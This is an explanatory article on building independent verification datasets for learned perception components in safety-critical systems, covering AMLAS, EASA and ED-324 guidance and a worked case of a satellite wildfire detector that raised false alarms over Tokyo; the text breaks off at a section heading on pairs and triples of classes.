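# Independent verification datasets for learned perception: covering operating conditions, terrain types and edge cases

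## What a verification dataset is and who asks for one

An independent verification dataset is a collection of sensor data with known correct answers, which people other than a model's developers gather, hold and use to test the finished model. Engineers build these datasets for learned perception components, the parts of an aircraft, car, satellite or medical device that interpret images or other sensor readings, for example to detect a fire or judge whether ground is passable. When an error could hurt someone, the people who approve or buy the system want evidence from outside the developers' own trials. Aviation regulators and standards bodies have written much of the guidance on what that evidence should be, and a good part of it is still in draft.

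### Why a code review is not enough

A learned perception component is usually a neural network: a very long sequence of multiplications and additions that begins with the pixel values of an image and ends with an output such as the probability that the image contains a fire. The numbers that do the multiplying, the weights, mean nothing at the start. Developers set them by training. They feed in an example whose right answer they know, a training program compares the network's output with that answer, and the program then nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Over many thousands of examples the errors shrink. In symbols, training searches for the weights w that make

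(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ its right answer, f the network, L a measure of the error and n the number of examples. The sum runs over the images that the developers happened to have. Safety depends on the images that the component will meet in service, and those do not appear in the formula.

Engineers gain confidence in conventional safety-critical software by writing down what the program must do, breaking each requirement into smaller ones and tracing these to lines of code that a reviewer can read. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain where this method fails for a learned component. The intended behaviour comes from training examples instead of "shall" statements, and nobody can interpret the individual weights, so an engineer has little to trace a requirement to. A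 requirement to detect small grass fires, for example, has no corresponding line of code.

Structural coverage, the usual measure of test thoroughness in aviation software, also fails for neural networks. It is the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have run. If a hand-written fire detector has a special rule for snow-covered ground and no test image contains snow, the coverage report will list that rule as untested, and engineers will know to find a snowy image. A neural network has no separate rule for snow and puts every image through the same arithmetic, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Coverage therefore can't distinguish a test set of one image from one with thousands of carefully chosen images.

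In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. For now, gaps that a code review might once have exposed will mostly be found through test data, if they are found at all. Mathematical analysis of networks may take over part of this work, and EASA is following that research.

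### Three datasets and their owners

AMLAS, the University of York's process for arguing that a learned component is safe, divides that data most clearly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires three separate datasets.

| Dataset | Who holds it | When it comes into use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | The developers | Throughout training and tuning | To set the weights and choose settings such as the size of the network |
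| Internal test data | The developers | After training, on each candidate model | To compare candidates and decide whether one is fit for release |
| Verification data | A verification team, separate from the developers | Only after the developers consider a model fit for release | To find realistic ways in which the finished model fails |

Internal test data are not enough, even though the model did not train on them, because developers consult them repeatedly. If a team tries fifty candidate models on the same thousand images and keeps the best, part of that model's score comes from luck with those particular images. Internal test data also tend to come from the same collection as the development data, so they have the same gaps. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from male patients, although doctors would use it on women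 too. A test set split at random from the same records would have had roughly the same proportion of men, and the hospital could have learned very little from a high score about the model's performance on women.

Developers collect data to make a model work, whereas the verification team in the AMLAS scheme collects data to test it "to breaking point" with situations that could occur in service. Hawkins and colleagues want the details of the verification data kept from the developers, who could always train a model to get one known image right without improving it on the kind of case the image represents.

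Dataset terms mean different things in different fields. In machine-learning papers, "validation data" are the examples on which developers tune a model during training, and AMLAS counts them as development data. In aviation, validation is the activity of checking that requirements are correct and complete, and verification is the activity of checking that a product meets them. A "test set" in a research paper usually means internal test data, which the developers held out for themselves. Aviation texts commonly speak of training, validation and test datasets, and there the test dataset is the nearest equivalent to verification data. EASA's usage has also varied. In a 2021 passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), it wrote of "training/validation/verification data sets". It is better to ask who held the data, and when the model was first exposed to them, than to rely on the name.

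### Operating domain, safety requirement, safety case

A test needs a statement of the conditions in which the component is supposed to work. These conditions are its operating domain, which many standards call the operational design domain (ODD). For a camera on a satellite, the domain might specify regions, seasons, cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It can also include equipment. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the makers of a cancer-screening system must define which types and configurations of X-ray machine may supply its images, because performance may vary between them.

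The boundary of the domain determines what counts as a failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in technical meetings with industry, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used "intended behaviour" for a model's output on inputs inside the domain and "unintended behaviour" for its output on inputs outside it. A fire missed under thin cloud therefore counts against the detector only if the domain includes thin cloud. Developers can make their test easier by defining the domain more narrowly, but then operators may use the component in fewer places. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants early on what the boundaries are and what the system should not do.

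Within the domain, a safety requirement states in measurable terms what the component must achieve. AMLAS gives the example of a self-driving car. At the system level, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The model is a neural network that draws boxes around people, so its requirement is more exact, and a verification team can check it by measuring the boxes. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

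Hawkins and colleagues say that performance requirements can come from the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the judgement of experts and users. The requirement for the learned component may be lighter if a clinician reviews every scan, or if a second, non-learned sensor covers the same hazard. A required detection rate also needs a stated domain, because detecting 95% of large forest fires in a dry summer is a different requirement from detecting 95% of all fires worldwide.

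The test result then goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its authors break a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something an outsider can inspect, such as a test report or a record of how a team collected its images. Under AMLAS the broad claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements that fall to it in its defined environment, and the team builds the argument in six stages:

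1. Safety assurance scoping: the team works out which of the whole system's safety requirements fall to the learned component.
2. Safety requirements: it turns these into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Data management: it specifies, gathers and checks the three datasets.
4. Model learning: the developers train the model and try it on the internal test data.
5. Model verification: the model meets the verification data.
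6. Model deployment: engineers integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a written argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template. The order of the stages is not strict, and after a failure in verification the team may have to return to the training, the data or even the requirements.

Verification results thus support the claim that the model meets its requirements, but the argument also needs a claim that the dataset was good enough for the job. Neither claim shows that the requirements themselves were right. AMLAS explicitly assumes that they were and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. A model could pass every test of its box sizes and still be dangerous because the required distance of 50 metres was too short.

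Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side, from the whole aircraft to the single item, and test each level against the matching requirements up the right side. EASA and the standards bodies add a second V for learned components, making a W. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first V in the draft joint standard described below covers the model's definition, training, validation and verification, and the second covers its implementation on real equipment and its integration with conventional systems. Developers train the model on powerful computers, but it will run on a small processor on board, and the move can change its behaviour slightly. They therefore need to confirm good results from the first V in the second.

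### The state of the guidance in December 2026

Most of the guidance is voluntary, unfinished or both. Version 1 of AMLAS was published in February 2021. It has no legal force, deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and advises against using it in isolation from each industry's safety standards. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes the common standards for European space projects, has a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, but its handbooks give advice and set no requirements. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization issued ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification", in 2024. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses safety over the whole life cycle of an AI system. The SAE document,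 published in March 2026, is an information report with no mandatory content.

EASA is the body closest to binding rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, gives objectives for AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise one of these objectives as performance testing on independent datasets that reflect operational conditions. EASA states in the foreword that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but it can apply the objectives to an individual applicant through the documents of a certification project. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and to systems that may operate with no person present.

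The rules began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to EASA's obligations under the European Union's AI Act. This first proposal covers models that learn from data, with or without labels, and a second was due in 2026 to add the general framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Progress has been slower than planned. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. The second proposal had not appeared by then either.

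The industry's own standard has been delayed too. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and the US-based SAE International have worked on it together since 2019, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and a presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

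The first issue of the standard, ED-324, will not cover the most critical uses. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first issue covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA has also said that it will at first reject applications with learned items at levels A or B, and accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, which suggests that the first issue will not settle that subject.

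The FAA has no general rules for learned components and proceeds case by case. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data, and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA also thinks the draft of ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the system that will actually fly. If that view prevails, a well-documented training process will do little to help applicants win approval, which will depend much more on the data they use to test the system.

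## A worked case: verification data for a satellite wildfire detector

Engineers at the University of York and Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, have applied the AMLAS process to a neural network designed to detect wildfires from orbit. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first fully developed safety case for a learned component. They give the requirements, datasets and test results in enough detail for readers to check them against each other. The model raised no false alarms in the developers' main internal test, but it raised many over Tokyo when tested on images that another organisation had collected.

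### The system and its hazards

The design uses eight CubeSats, small satellites of a standard format, orbiting 450 km above the Earth. Each carries a visible and infrared camera that takes a 2,100 by 1,575 pixel image every five seconds. A satellite this small can't transmit all its images. In an eight-minute pass over a ground station, it could send about 30 full images of 20.4 megabytes each, while 30 text alerts would take 0.12 seconds. The neural network therefore runs on board. It marks the pixels it classifies as burning, and the satellite sends the fire's position and time before any other data. The emergency services then decide how to respond.

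The developers intended the model for use worldwide, but the safety case covers its deployment only in Oregon. Ireland, Donnell and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Modular Toolbox for On-Board Data Processing and Information Extraction* that they chose the state for its many recent wildfires. In 2020 alone, fires there burned 400,000 hectares, destroyed thousands of homes and killed 11 people.

The team identified two hazards. Emergency services might miss a fire or go to the wrong place, allowing the fire to grow. They might also respond to a fire that does not exist, which would take crews away from real ones. Over time, frequent false alarms may also lead operators to ignore the alerts or switch the system off.

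The team derived four requirements for the whole service from these hazards: locate a fire within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, find 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), which publishes fire detections from instruments on several satellites. Reporting within three hours depends mostly on how often a satellite passes overhead, so the team did not assign that requirement to the model. Ireland, Donnell and colleagues calculated that meeting it with a single ground station would take 188 satellites, far more than the eight in the safety case.

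The other three became measurable requirements on the model, and the team added a fourth on robustness:

1. Position: every point that the model marks as fire must lie less than 6 pixels outside the boundary of the real fire.
2. Detection: the model must find 95% of real fires that satisfy the Schroeder conditions, an accepted threshold for labelling active fire in satellite data.
3. False alarms: the model must not report a fire where there is none more than 52 times a month.
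4. Robustness: the model must meet the first three requirements across all the in-scope classes of the condition table.

The numbers come from the geometry of the images and the record of FIRMS. Images from Landsat-8, the American satellite that supplied the training data, have 30-metre pixels, so six pixels span 180 metres, just inside the 200-metre limit. The planned camera has a finest resolution of 10 metres a pixel. Six pixels would then span only 60 metres, so the team would have to restate the requirement if the model worked on images that fine.

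The 95% figure comes from FIRMS, which misses about 5% of fires. FIRMS also makes around 5,000 wildfire detections a month in the United States, about 52 of them false. Hawkins and colleagues treat this national figure of 52 as indicative of the performance needed in Oregon. This is generous to the model, because 52 false alarms are about 1% of detections nationally but would be a much larger share in one state, which has only a fraction of the country's fires.

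### The condition table

The robustness requirement depends on a list of the conditions that affect how a fire looks from above. Hawkins recalls in *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (2023) that the hardest parts of such work are specifying the requirements and showing that the data are sufficient. The condition table helps with both because it defines where the model must work and what the datasets must contain.

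| Factor | Classes in scope | Classes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Land type | Temperate rainforest, agricultural, urban, industrial, grassland | Desert, sea |
| Fire size | 30 to 60 m, 60 to 90 m, 90 m and over (each side) | Under 30 m |
| Fire intensity | Above the Schroeder conditions, far above them | Below them |
| Cloud, as share of the image tile | None, under 25%, 25–50%, 50–80%, over 80% | None excluded |
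| Time of day | Early morning (7–9), midday (12–2), late afternoon (4–6) | Night |
| Time of year | Winter, spring, summer, autumn | None excluded |

The exclusions remove some of the hardest cases. A fire less than 30 metres across is smaller than one Landsat pixel, and a fire below the Schroeder conditions is too faint for the accepted labelling method. Heavy cloud remains in scope, even where it covers more than 80% of a tile. The model would presumably not have to find a fire completely hidden by cloud, because such a fire would not meet the Schroeder conditions in the image, but it would still have to find one visible through a gap.

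The team then wrote ten requirements for the data under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The images had to resemble those from the planned satellite in resolution, spectral bands and viewing angle, and to include samples with and without fire. Labels had to locate each fire to within 6 pixels, the same tolerance as for the model. The datasets also had to contain combinations of the in-scope classes, which required many more examples than one per class because the possible combinations multiply. Balance did not require equal numbers, but the team had to justify the distribution it chose.

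### Development data and internal results

The developers trained the model on an existing collection of Landsat-8 images of South America from 2018. They selected areas that included urban, agricultural and grazing land, as well as parts of Chile and Argentina with plenty of temperate rainforest. Each image came with a mask showing which pixels were on fire. An algorithm had produced the masks by applying a complex set of rules to seven of the satellite's spectral bands and other information about each image, and nobody had corrected them by hand. The developers compared some of the masks with the visible images and accepted a small level of error as normal for a large dataset. Hawkins and colleagues name one likely error, which is that the labels may show intense heat in urban settings as active fire.

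The model is a U-Net, a neural network that classifies every pixel of an image. It uses one blue band and two short-wave infrared bands. An early version worked on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed significant areas of fire. The dataset had too few fires cut off by the edge of a tile, although the satellite's software would often cut through a fire when dividing a frame into tiles. The developers split the tiles into 48 by 48 pixels to make the examples more realistic. They also included more tiles with fire than would occur naturally, because burning pixels are rare.

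To compare candidate models, they measured how well the model's mask matched the label's mask with a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one of the masks)

An IoU score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The developers calculated the score separately for fire and non-fire pixels and averaged the two. The mean was 0.93 on 1,000 labelled tiles from the same South American collection. They counted a tile as a miss if its IoU for fire was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if its IoU for non-fire was below 0.99. They chose both thresholds after analysing the scores. By this count the model had 8 misses and no false alarms, and its position error was always less than 6 pixels. The developers concluded that it had found 99.2% of fires and met the requirements.

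These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they depend on how many tiles contained fire. Eight misses in 1,000 tiles is a miss rate of 0.8% only if every tile contained fire. If half did, the rate was 1.6%. The model met the 95% requirement if at least 160 tiles contained fire, so the conclusion about misses is probably safe. But if nearly all the tiles contained fire, the model was tested on few empty ones, and zero false alarms is only weak evidence that it rarely raises them.

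The false-alarm threshold was also lenient. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so on a tile without fire the model could wrongly mark 23 pixels as fire and still score just over 0.99 for non-fire. Those pixels would cover about two hectares, while the smallest fire in scope covers one pixel. The test was short too. A single frame from the planned camera contains more than 1,400 tiles of this size, so 1,000 tiles represent less than five seconds of operation.

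Sources give conflicting figures. Ireland, Donnell and colleagues reported that the model correctly identified 100% of fires and 99.2% of clear cases, but the safety case gives these percentages the other way round. The project's own guidance, the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, also describes the 0.8% as missed fires.

The developers used a second internal test set, from Oregon, to see how the model handled continuous imagery and some edge cases. They divided large Landsat-8 images into 1,428 tiles, ran the model on each and put the results back together. The images had no labels, so the developers compared the output with them by eye and found no missed fires.

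### The verification images

A team from another organisation, which had not helped build the model, collected the verification data. It looked for a set of images that the satellite might realistically take within the scope of the safety case, that varied in the important features of the condition table, and that included interesting or difficult cases. The images showed new places but again came from Landsat-8, so the type of sensor did not change. The team chose one region to represent each land type. The risk of this shortcut depends on how much each type varies around the world.

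| Land type | Region | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Temperate rainforest | New Zealand | The team classed all of it as temperate rainforest |
| Agricultural | North Dakota | Farms and ranches use 90% of the land |
| Urban | Greater Tokyo | It is the world's most populous metropolitan area |
| Industrial | Southern New England | It has extensive and varied industry |
| Grassland | The Canadian prairie | Large areas are temperate grassland and shrubland |

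None of these regions is in South America or Oregon. A model that had learned what Chilean forest looks like, for example, would have to recognise a fire in a New Zealand forest.

The team looked up the locations of active fires in each region in the FIRMS database and downloaded Landsat-8 images of those places, which saved it from searching through thousands of images without fires. However, fires that FIRMS misses, some of which may be small or cool, were unlikely to be included, so the team could not use the set to test whether the new detector would find them.

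The team chose small fires, less than 30 metres at their longest, and large ones, more than 100 metres. It added images with no active fire to test for false alarms, and the developers did not know which images these were. It also chose clear images, images with less than 10% cloud cover and images with more than 50%. It combined land type, fire size and cloud cover to make the test cases and, where relevant, looked for unusual features in individual images.

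The fire sizes do not match the condition table. The small fires, under 30 metres, belong to a class that the table excludes, and the team did not deliberately select any fires between 30 and 100 metres, a range that includes two of the three sizes in scope. Success on the small fires is encouraging, since larger fires should be easier to see, but it doesn't directly test the required sizes. The cloud classes have a similar gap between 10% and 50%. Hawkins and colleagues also do not list fire intensity, time of day or season among the features they varied, although the robustness requirement covers all three.

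### Verification results

Hawkins and colleagues graded each image separately. An image passed if the model met every requirement on it, and otherwise they recorded which requirement the model failed. A single image can show whether the model found a particular fire, put it in the right place and marked nothing else, but it cannot establish a rate such as 95%.

The model failed on every urban image, making a large number of false detections in each. The only other failure was case 4, where the model's mask did not line up closely enough with the real fire. The authors could not explain this and were still investigating when they published. The model met the requirements on all the remaining images.

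The developers had reviewed their data and found that it included urban land and a good balance of features, so a lack of urban examples does not explain the sharp contrast with internal testing. Tokyo is far larger and denser than most of the towns in the South American images, so it may look different from them. The training data may have included too few bright roofs or concentrated sources of heat for the model to learn that these are not fires.

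Another possible explanation, more troubling for anyone who relies on internal tests, is that the labelling algorithm marked hot urban surfaces as fire and the model learned to do the same. The same algorithm labelled the internal test tiles, so those labels would have contained the same mistake, and the developers would have counted a hot roof classified as fire as a correct detection. A larger test set from the same collection would have repeated the error. The University of York similarly warns that the internal rate of 0% rests on labels generated by an algorithm, some of which probably show fire where there was none.

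The verification team had no ready-made labels for its images and judged the results by eye, which removed that source of agreement. The team therefore changed both the locations and the method of deciding what was a fire, and the two effects cannot be separated from the published results. One way to separate them would be to run the model on South American cities and have people inspect each detection. Many false alarms there would suggest a problem with the labels, while a small number would suggest something particular to Tokyo. The answer affects how to fix the model, because adding images of Asian cities would not help much if their labels contained the same error.

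Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the model is unsuitable for detecting fires in urban areas and that the safety case should state this as a limitation of use. York's guidance says more narrowly that the system should not be deployed in conditions like those of heavily built-up Tokyo. The evidence directly supports the narrower statement, but the broader one is safer until someone tests the model on other cities.

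The limitation changes what the team can claim in the safety case. The condition table includes urban land, so the model fails the robustness requirement as written. It can meet the requirement only if the team removes urban land from the operating domain, or retrains the model and tests it again. The drawback of removing urban land is that fires near towns are among the most important to catch in a state where fires have destroyed thousands of homes. The satellite will also still photograph towns, so the operators would need a way to apply the limitation, such as using a map of built-up areas to discard alerts from those areas or send them for a second check.

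The developers knew that the model can't distinguish a wildfire from an intentional fire or another source of intense heat, so the satellite follows its text alert with a compressed picture that an expert on the ground can check. This safeguard would work for an occasional doubtful case, but less well if every pass over a city produced many of them.

The project had one team develop the training and verification data together for its other model, which maps burnt land for commercial customers after a fire. The team took the two datasets from separate fires and decided on the split before it began work on the model. York's guidance allows this weaker arrangement because errors in those maps do not directly threaten life.

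### Flights and further tests

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that the detector has flown or that anyone has repeated the verification. Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it had not yet been deployed. Instead, they ran the model on flight-type hardware in a simulated pass over Oregon, where the number of false alarms ranged from 0 to 96 depending on how strictly they read doubtful pixels. According to Ireland, Donnell and colleagues, the system took 4.84 seconds to turn an image into an alert, just within the five seconds between frames. The University of York's project page, *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, also describes a demonstration system tested in a mission simulator.

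Craft Prospect's flight plans focused on software other than the wildfire detector. The October 2022 company roadmap in *The Astral Intelligence Toolbox* (Ireland, 2022) gave dates for flying the company's cloud-detection model and presented wildfire alerts only as a sample application. A year later, the company still described the detector as a case study and expected full applications to fly from 2024. Its own planned satellite, OPS-SAT VOLT, had not launched when Kulu's satellite catalogue entry, *OPS-SAT VOLT Spacecraft*, was last updated in December 2024. The entry gave 2026 as the expected launch year and mentioned no fire detector.

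The company's performance figures had changed by October 2023, when Ireland, Crawshaw and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Modular, Reconfigurable and Portable Framework for On-Board Data Processing* that the detector correctly identified 99.6% of fires and 97.2% of clear cases. They did not explain the difference, which may reflect a new model, new test data or a new way of counting, and their slides did not mention the urban limitation. If the 97.2% refers to tiles, the model would wrongly report fire in about 40 of the roughly 1,400 tiles in a single frame with no fires, while the requirement allows 52 false alarms in a month.

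A prototype for FireSat, a planned satellite constellation dedicated to wildfires, launched in March 2025, and more satellites followed in 2026. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *FireSat satellites launch to boost global wildfire detection from space* reports that the prototype captured a small roadside fire in Oregon. Google Research describes what is apparently the same fire and says existing satellite systems were not sensitive enough to identify it. FireSat uses a different sensor and different software, so its results are not evidence about Craft Prospect's model. But a verification team that searched for test images through FIRMS would probably have missed that fire.

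## Listing the operating conditions and measuring coverage

Hawkins and colleagues could identify urban land as the wildfire detector's weak point because they had listed its operating conditions before testing it. If a condition is missing from the list, nobody looks for images of it, and the omission won't show up in the coverage figures, which are calculated only from listed conditions. Most of the judgement therefore goes into writing the condition table. Measuring how well a dataset covers the table is largely arithmetic, although the results can mislead.

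### From intended use to a list of factors

A verification team starts from a plain description of the intended use, such as "find wildfires in Oregon in daylight with a satellite camera". It then asks what could change the image without changing the right answer. For example, a grass fire looks different under thin cloud but is still a grass fire. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for variation within the domain (such as differences between patients or between forests), outside influences such as weather, and known ways the technology fails. EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, notes that the model's description may need factors that the whole system's description lacks, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration.

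For a camera in orbit or on a ground vehicle, the search usually produces a list like this one:

| Factor | Effect on the data | Public classes or measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Land cover | Changes the colour, texture and heat of the background | ESA WorldCover (11 classes), IGBP (17 classes) |
| Climate zone | Changes the vegetation, dryness and haze | Köppen-Geiger (5 main groups, 30 subtypes) |
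| Season | Changes leaves, crops, snow and the height of the sun | Month, snow cover, growth stage |
| Light | Changes shadows, glare and contrast | Angle of the sun, illuminance in lux |
| Weather | Hides, blurs or wets the scene | Cloud share, visibility, rainfall; ISO 34503 for roads |
| Sensor state | Adds blur, noise, dirt or missing pixels | Engineering measurements of the sensor |
| Surface (ground vehicles) | Changes texture, grip and reflections | ISO 34503 for roads; the team's own classes off-road |
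| Vegetation (ground vehicles) | Hides the ground or resembles an obstacle | Height, density, thickness of stems |

Using public classifications saves work and lets outsiders repeat the measurement. The Köppen-Geiger system uses monthly temperature and rainfall to sort land into tropical, arid, temperate, cold and polar climates, each with subtypes. Global maps of these climates and of land cover let a team look up an image's classes from its coordinates. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing the operating domain of automated road vehicles, divides conditions into scenery (which includes the road surface), environmental conditions such as weather and light, and dynamic elements such as traffic. It covers open country in much less detail. There, tall grass may hide a ditch or register as a solid wall on a laser scanner, and a track passable in August may be deep mud in November.

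The wildfire table omits conditions that these systems cover. It has no climate factor, although western Oregon is temperate with dry summers and much of the east is cold and semi-arid. Its only forest class is temperate rainforest, which suits the wet coast. Open pine forests grow across much of the drier interior and also burn, but they have no class in the table, so a detector could pass a test in every cell without being tested on one.

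However, mapmakers did not design their classes around the conditions that make detection difficult for a particular sensor. The "built-up" class of a land-cover map includes both a village street and central Tokyo, and the detector's false alarms may well depend on the difference. A team may need to split such a class by building density, or merge two classes that look the same in its camera images.

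According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so test cases should cover all the essential ones. Car makers often organise test cases with a classification tree, in which each factor branches into its classes and a test case takes one class from each factor. The paper describes these trees as too simple for a complex operating domain. EASA allows the permitted range of one factor to depend on the value of another.

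### Setting the classes and recording the exclusions

Factors such as cloud cover and fire size vary continuously, so the team has to divide them into classes. AMLAS asks for an argument supporting the chosen levels. A good boundary lies where something changes for the sensor or the safety requirement. The wildfire sizes of 30, 60 and 90 metres correspond to one, two and three Landsat-8 pixels along each side. That is a sensible reason to choose these sizes for Landsat images, but it would not apply to the planned camera, whose finest pixels are 10 metres wide. A fire 30 metres across would fill about nine of those pixels instead of one.

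Every possible image should also fall into exactly one class of each factor. The wildfire table breaks this rule in two places. It divides fires above the Schroeder conditions into "above" and "far above" the threshold without giving a figure, so two people could sort the same fire differently. Its times of day are 7 to 9 a.m., 12 to 2 p.m. and 4 to 6 p.m., which leaves no class for an image taken at 10:30 a.m.

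That gap matters because the test images came from Landsat-8, whose sun-synchronous orbit takes it over each place at nearly the same local solar time on every visit. Its daytime passes cross the equator at about 10 in the morning, and they come within an hour of that time at the latitudes of Oregon and the five verification regions. In summer, a pass over Oregon may come close to noon by the clock, so some images might count as midday, but ordinary daytime images from Landsat-8 cannot fill the early-morning or late-afternoon classes.

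The planned satellites would also be sun-synchronous, in orbits that "reflect" those of Landsat-8 and the European Sentinel-2 satellites. If all eight pass in mid-morning, the detector will never process images taken in late-afternoon light, and a single mid-morning class should replace the three in the table. If they pass at different hours, the team needs test images from another source.

Each exclusion also needs a reason and a note of what will happen when the excluded condition occurs anyway. The wildfire table leaves out fires under 30 metres, which are smaller than one Landsat pixel. Since large fires start small, the satellite may report a fire only after it has grown, and the safety case for the whole system has to allow for that delay. A useful record would give the pixel size as the reason, the delay as the consequence and the name of the person who accepted the delay.

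Engineers also separate conditions that cannot occur from those that can occur but are outside the design domain. EASA wants developers to identify infeasible combinations, edge cases and outliers while they define the domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use categories of data to work out the requirements for a model, its possible effects on the rest of the aircraft and the architecture around it. An impossible combination needs no test image and no rule in the software. In the wildfire case, however, a fire at night is outside the domain but will certainly happen, so the software needs a rule for images taken in the dark.

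EASA then expects experts to review the factors, their ranges and the dependencies between them. It asks for experts on both the model and the system it will be part of. For a wildfire detector, it would make sense to include someone who has fought fires in Oregon and would probably notice the missing pine forests quickly.

### Four properties the data must have

With the table settled, AMLAS turns it into requirements on the data under four headings.

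Relevance is how closely the data match the domain the model will work in. For a detector on a car, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that every image should come from a sensor position representative of the one on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views. For a system that reads X-rays in British hospitals, the images should come from the types of machine those hospitals use. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) similarly recommends collecting data with equipment and a process as close as possible to those used in operation.

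Completeness is how much of the table the data cover. The dataset for a car that will drive at all hours needs images taken in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and on city streets lit by lamps. The rest of this section is mostly about how to measure completeness.

Accuracy concerns the labels and other information attached to each sample. If a car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, telling labellers to mark "the position of the pedestrian" is too vague. AMLAS gives the more exact instruction to record whichever edge of the pedestrian is closest to the road.

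Balance describes how samples are distributed. A dataset with equal numbers of each answer, such as fire and no fire, can still be unbalanced in another way, for example if nearly all the fires are in summer. The numbers need not be equal, but the team has to justify any imbalance.

Improving one property can worsen another. For example, a team that lacks late-afternoon images could take some from a different satellite. This would improve completeness but reduce relevance, because the other sensor has a different pixel size and different spectral bands. AMLAS also permits simulated or altered images where real ones are too dangerous or expensive to collect, but the team must show that the differences from reality do not matter, which can be hard.

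### Counting cells

EASA sets out its main coverage requirement in objective DM-08. The anticipated way to meet it includes checking that the test data span the entire operating domain and are sufficiently complete and representative. The text does not define "sufficiently", so applicants have to propose a measure and defend it.

The strictest common measure counts cells. If the table has n factors and factor i has kᵢ classes, the number of cells is

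N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

and cell coverage is the number of required cells with at least one sample, divided by the number of required cells. AMLAS illustrates this with a system that sorts road signs into 43 types. Its designers care about seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, from 0% to 70% of the sign. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells. A systematic check might find, for instance, that the data have no 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, early in the morning.

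Hawkins and colleagues write that complete coverage is not possible for most practical systems, and they ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps do not undermine the safety case. For the half-hidden 40 mph sign, the team might argue that the model reads 30 mph signs correctly in the same conditions, but a sceptical reviewer may reject that argument by analogy.

The wildfire table has five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five cloud classes, three times of day and four seasons in scope:

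5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 cells

Explaining the data requirements, Hawkins and colleagues write that the datasets must include items for each combination of these features. Taken literally, that means at least 1,800 images with fires in the verification data alone, one for each combination. Landsat-8 cannot supply images for the 1,200 combinations set in the early morning or late afternoon. The total also leaves out images without fires, which have no fire size or intensity but still vary in land type, cloud, time and season. Covering them adds 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 300 combinations. Images without fires are meant to expose errors such as the false alarms over Tokyo, which were the detector's worst failures.

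Each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Adding three classes of sensor state would raise the total from 1,800 to 5,400, and adding five climate groups would then raise it to 27,000. A team that counts only whole cells has an incentive to leave factors out, because a smaller table gives a better score.

### Pairs and triples of classes

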